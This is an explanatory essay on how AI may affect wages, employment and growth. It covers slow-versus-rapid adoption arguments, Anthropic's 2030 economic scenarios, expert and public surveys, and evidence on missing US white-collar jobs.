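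More efficient machines don't necessarily push wages down. If computers became 13 times better at both research and bookkeeping, each hour of human bookkeeping would still be worth the same amount of research. The wage would fall only if research became less valuable once there was 13 times as much of it. Wages therefore depend as much on demand for what computers produce as on the number of computers.

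Horses are the usual counterexample to the argument that comparative advantage will keep people employed. Using a horse for some work would always have freed a tractor for something better, but that work was often worth less than the horse's feed. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960. Unlike horses, people can own machines, vote to tax them and prefer to buy from each other, which could protect their incomes for reasons unrelated to comparative advantage.

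The argument also makes "more cheaply" in the survey's definition of HLMI more ambiguous, because a computer that could be doing valuable research isn't really cheaper than a bookkeeper who earns $30.

Models of full automation differ widely on wages. In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income shrinks towards zero, though a tiny share of a vastly larger economy might still be a good income. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of possible economic futures, includes a harsher scenario in which wages collapse and the economy then grows by 18% a year. In both cases, the incomes of people who own no capital would lag far behind economic growth.

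### The case for slow adoption

The best-known argument for slow adoption is "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI's importance to that of the industrial revolution, but call it "normal" because they expect it to spread as earlier technologies did, in separate stages. Researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organisations and laws change to make the most of them. Better models speed up the early stages, but the later ones depend on how fast people and institutions can adapt.

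Electricity followed this pattern. As the historian Paul David described in 1990, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, almost two decades after the first power stations, and took another 20 years to reach half. Factory owners first replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor. The big productivity gains came only when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building.

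Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI is adopted most slowly in the most consequential uses, because mistakes there can do serious harm and developers can discover them only through real use. In their example, software for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in the developer's own tests. When researchers checked it at a hospital, it missed two-thirds of cases.

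In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, Narayanan (2026) extends the argument to AI that improves itself. He takes the possibility seriously, but says no achievement in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. He says his claim that AI will spread like earlier technologies applies only if there is no sharp break, such as one caused by self-improving AI. That is a large exception, because many of the earliest forecasts for full automation depend on such a break.

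### The case for rapid adoption

People who expect rapid adoption point to the amount of money at stake. Mechanize, a start-up that Ege Erdil co-founded in 2025, put the total pay of American workers at about $18 trillion a year. Few earlier technologies could have replaced more than a small part of that labour. If wages make up 60% of a company's costs and machines do the same work for a tenth of the price, its total costs fall by 54%. The company could then cut its prices, and a competitor that kept its human staff would have to match them or lose customers.

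Existing firms also don't all have to reorganise, because new ones can replace them. A company that starts with AI has no old departments to merge or staff to persuade. Established firms might find AI easier to adopt than electricity if AI systems work as what the Carnegie Endowment paper calls "drop-in remote workers". Most firms already know how to give a new remote employee an email account, documents and a manager. Unlike an electric motor, such a worker could also do much of the reorganising.

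AI agents can take on work quickly. Business Today reports that agents at Anthropic worked more hours than people for the first time in March 2026, and that by August the agents that employees directed interactively were working six times as many hours as those employees. Yet the company still needs people, and 95% of its staff expected it to have more employees within a year, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. Anthropic is also far from a typical employer, since it makes the technology and its staff are keen to use it.

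Wider evidence doesn't fully support either side. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a paper on the website of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, compares what American firms predicted about their own use of AI from 2023 to 2026 with what they did. At first they adopted it more slowly than they had predicted, then briefly faster, and recently at about the predicted rate. Firms therefore seem to be getting better at judging the obstacles. But using AI for some tasks is much easier than replacing an entire job, so the figures can't show how firms would respond to a machine that could do a whole job.

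The case for rapid adoption is strongest for computer work in markets that new firms can easily enter, such as software, design and marketing. It is much weaker for hospitals, schools, courts and building sites, where a cheaper competitor needs permission, equipment or public trust. If tasks are complements, these slower sectors would limit growth in the whole economy, even if competition forced firms in other sectors to automate within a few years. Most firms could therefore adopt automation very quickly while a fully automated economy remained a long way off.

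### Three scenarios for 2030

In September 2026, Korinek and colleagues published a model of the US economy that adds up the effects of AI on separate tasks. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* presents three scenarios for 2030 and doesn't say which is most likely. The table combines its figures with the shares of tasks in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) and the unemployment rates in The National's *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (2026).

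| Scenario | Tasks for which AI is in use | GDP compared with no AI | White-collar unemployment | Workers' share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | +1.6% | 2.9% | 59.4% |
| Substantial | 12% | +8.3% | 4.5% | 56.1% |
| Extreme | – | +32.4% | 17.9% | 45.2% |

In the substantial scenario, AI can do half of all knowledge work, mostly without help, but people still do most of that work without AI. Under the harmonic-mean formula, output would rise by about 14% if 12% of tasks took no time. The model's 8.3% increase is roughly what the formula would give if AI saved two-thirds of the time on those tasks.

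In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn about $20 trillion, almost exactly what they would have earned without AI. Nearly all the extra output goes to the owners of capital. Pay for knowledge workers falls by more than 10%, while pay in other occupations rises.

The model leaves out highly capable robots, so even its extreme scenario is far from full automation. It also omits government responses and recessions. Some economists who reviewed it thought the extreme scenario was closer to a thought experiment than a forecast, and some doubted that the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink. Others thought it might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

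### What economists and AI experts expect

A survey by Ezra Karger and colleagues, published in spring 2026, asked respondents to predict economic growth under three scenarios for AI progress to 2030. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 specialists in the AI industry and AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, according to klementoninvesting's *How fast is AI going to develop?*.

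Every group expected almost no extra growth from slow progress and an extra 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year from moderate progress. Even with rapid progress towards something like AGI, only the AI industry specialists expected growth above 4% a year. Chivers (2026), in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI*, describes the results more dramatically, with growth in the fastest scenarios reaching levels not seen since the Second World War and a smaller share of people in the labour force. The US economy grew by more than 4% a year on average in the 1960s, so the growth comparison probably fits only the highest forecasts.

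A forecast of 4% growth can be consistent with expecting something like AGI over the same period. If growth without AI would be 2%, five years at 4% would make the economy about 10% larger than it would have been without AI. In the harmonic-mean formula, machines would need to make only 9% of tasks free to produce that gain. Respondents who expected slow adoption or lasting bottlenecks could easily believe both forecasts. Respondents may also have found it hard to imagine growth rates that no rich country has experienced.

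### Whether people disagree about AI or about the economy

In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) tried to find out why expectations differ so much. In August 2026 they asked 10,980 US adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees mostly the same questions.

| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
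| Average share of their own work they expect AI to be able to do by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| Say AI cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less (of those who use it at work) | 26% | 59% |
| Growth in 2030 implied by the median person's answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The 28% is for adults with jobs. The growth figures come from *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, which also reports that the two groups had similar views of what AI can do now. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the relationship was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the groups differ much more about what AI will be able to do than about how that would affect jobs. Differences in beliefs about how much time AI saves accounted for the largest part of the gap in implied growth.

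The growth figures of 5.4% and 17.1%, however, can't show whether the two groups disagree about how the economy works. The researchers calculated them by putting each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model, which assumed the same economy for everyone. The similar link between automation and unemployment is better evidence, but it concerns only one effect.

The public's implied forecast of 5.4% is also higher than the 401 members of the public in Karger's survey expected even with rapid progress. The surveys reached different people and the model's estimate may be too high, but the difference resembles the one between HLMI and FAOL. Questions about AI's effect on particular work again led to a forecast of faster change than a question about the economy as a whole.

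In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely extreme events were, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year. The experts' median was over 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained when both groups assumed that AI progress had become three or ten times faster. Many of the experts thought such an acceleration implied AGI, while the superforecasters were divided about that and expected physical obstacles and human intervention to limit the effects. With only 18 participants, the study is weak evidence, but it suggests that better forecasts of capabilities wouldn't settle the disagreement about AI's effects among people who have studied them.

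### Missing white-collar jobs

So far, AI has had no obvious effect on total employment in the United States. IBTimes UK's *'Sugarcoating the Risk'* describes an analysis that McCrory published in July 2026, when the latest unemployment rate was 4.2%. He found that unemployment had not worsened in the occupations where people most often use Claude to automate tasks, relative to those where they use it much less. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned in May 2025 that unemployment could reach 10 to 20% within one to five years, and most of that period is still to come.

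A November report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two organisations that study work, suggests that unemployment may be the wrong thing to measure. Irwin and Brown (2026) explain in *1m+ missing jobs* that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report finds that the missing jobs result from employers not hiring workers, rather than dismissing them.

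This could explain why McCrory found no increase. Statistics on unemployment by occupation usually classify people by their last job, so a graduate who has never worked as an accountant doesn't count as an unemployed accountant. The report also found that in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8% below its average since 2021. The share hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

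The report warns that AI may not explain all the missing jobs. Higher interest rates make companies less willing to expand, and many had hired far too many people during the pandemic. Something else probably started the decline, because April 2023 was only five months after the release of ChatGPT, when few companies could have replaced anyone with it. The figure of 1.5 million also depends on the assumption that the earlier trend would have continued, which nobody can check.

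More recent data point the other way. Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, reports that in October vacancies rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, two of the fields that seem most exposed to AI. But the economy-wide hiring rate stayed at 3.4%, and employers can advertise jobs without filling them. Several years of data on hiring by age and occupation would be more informative than one month's vacancies, especially if the data covered firms that face the same interest rates but use AI to different degrees.
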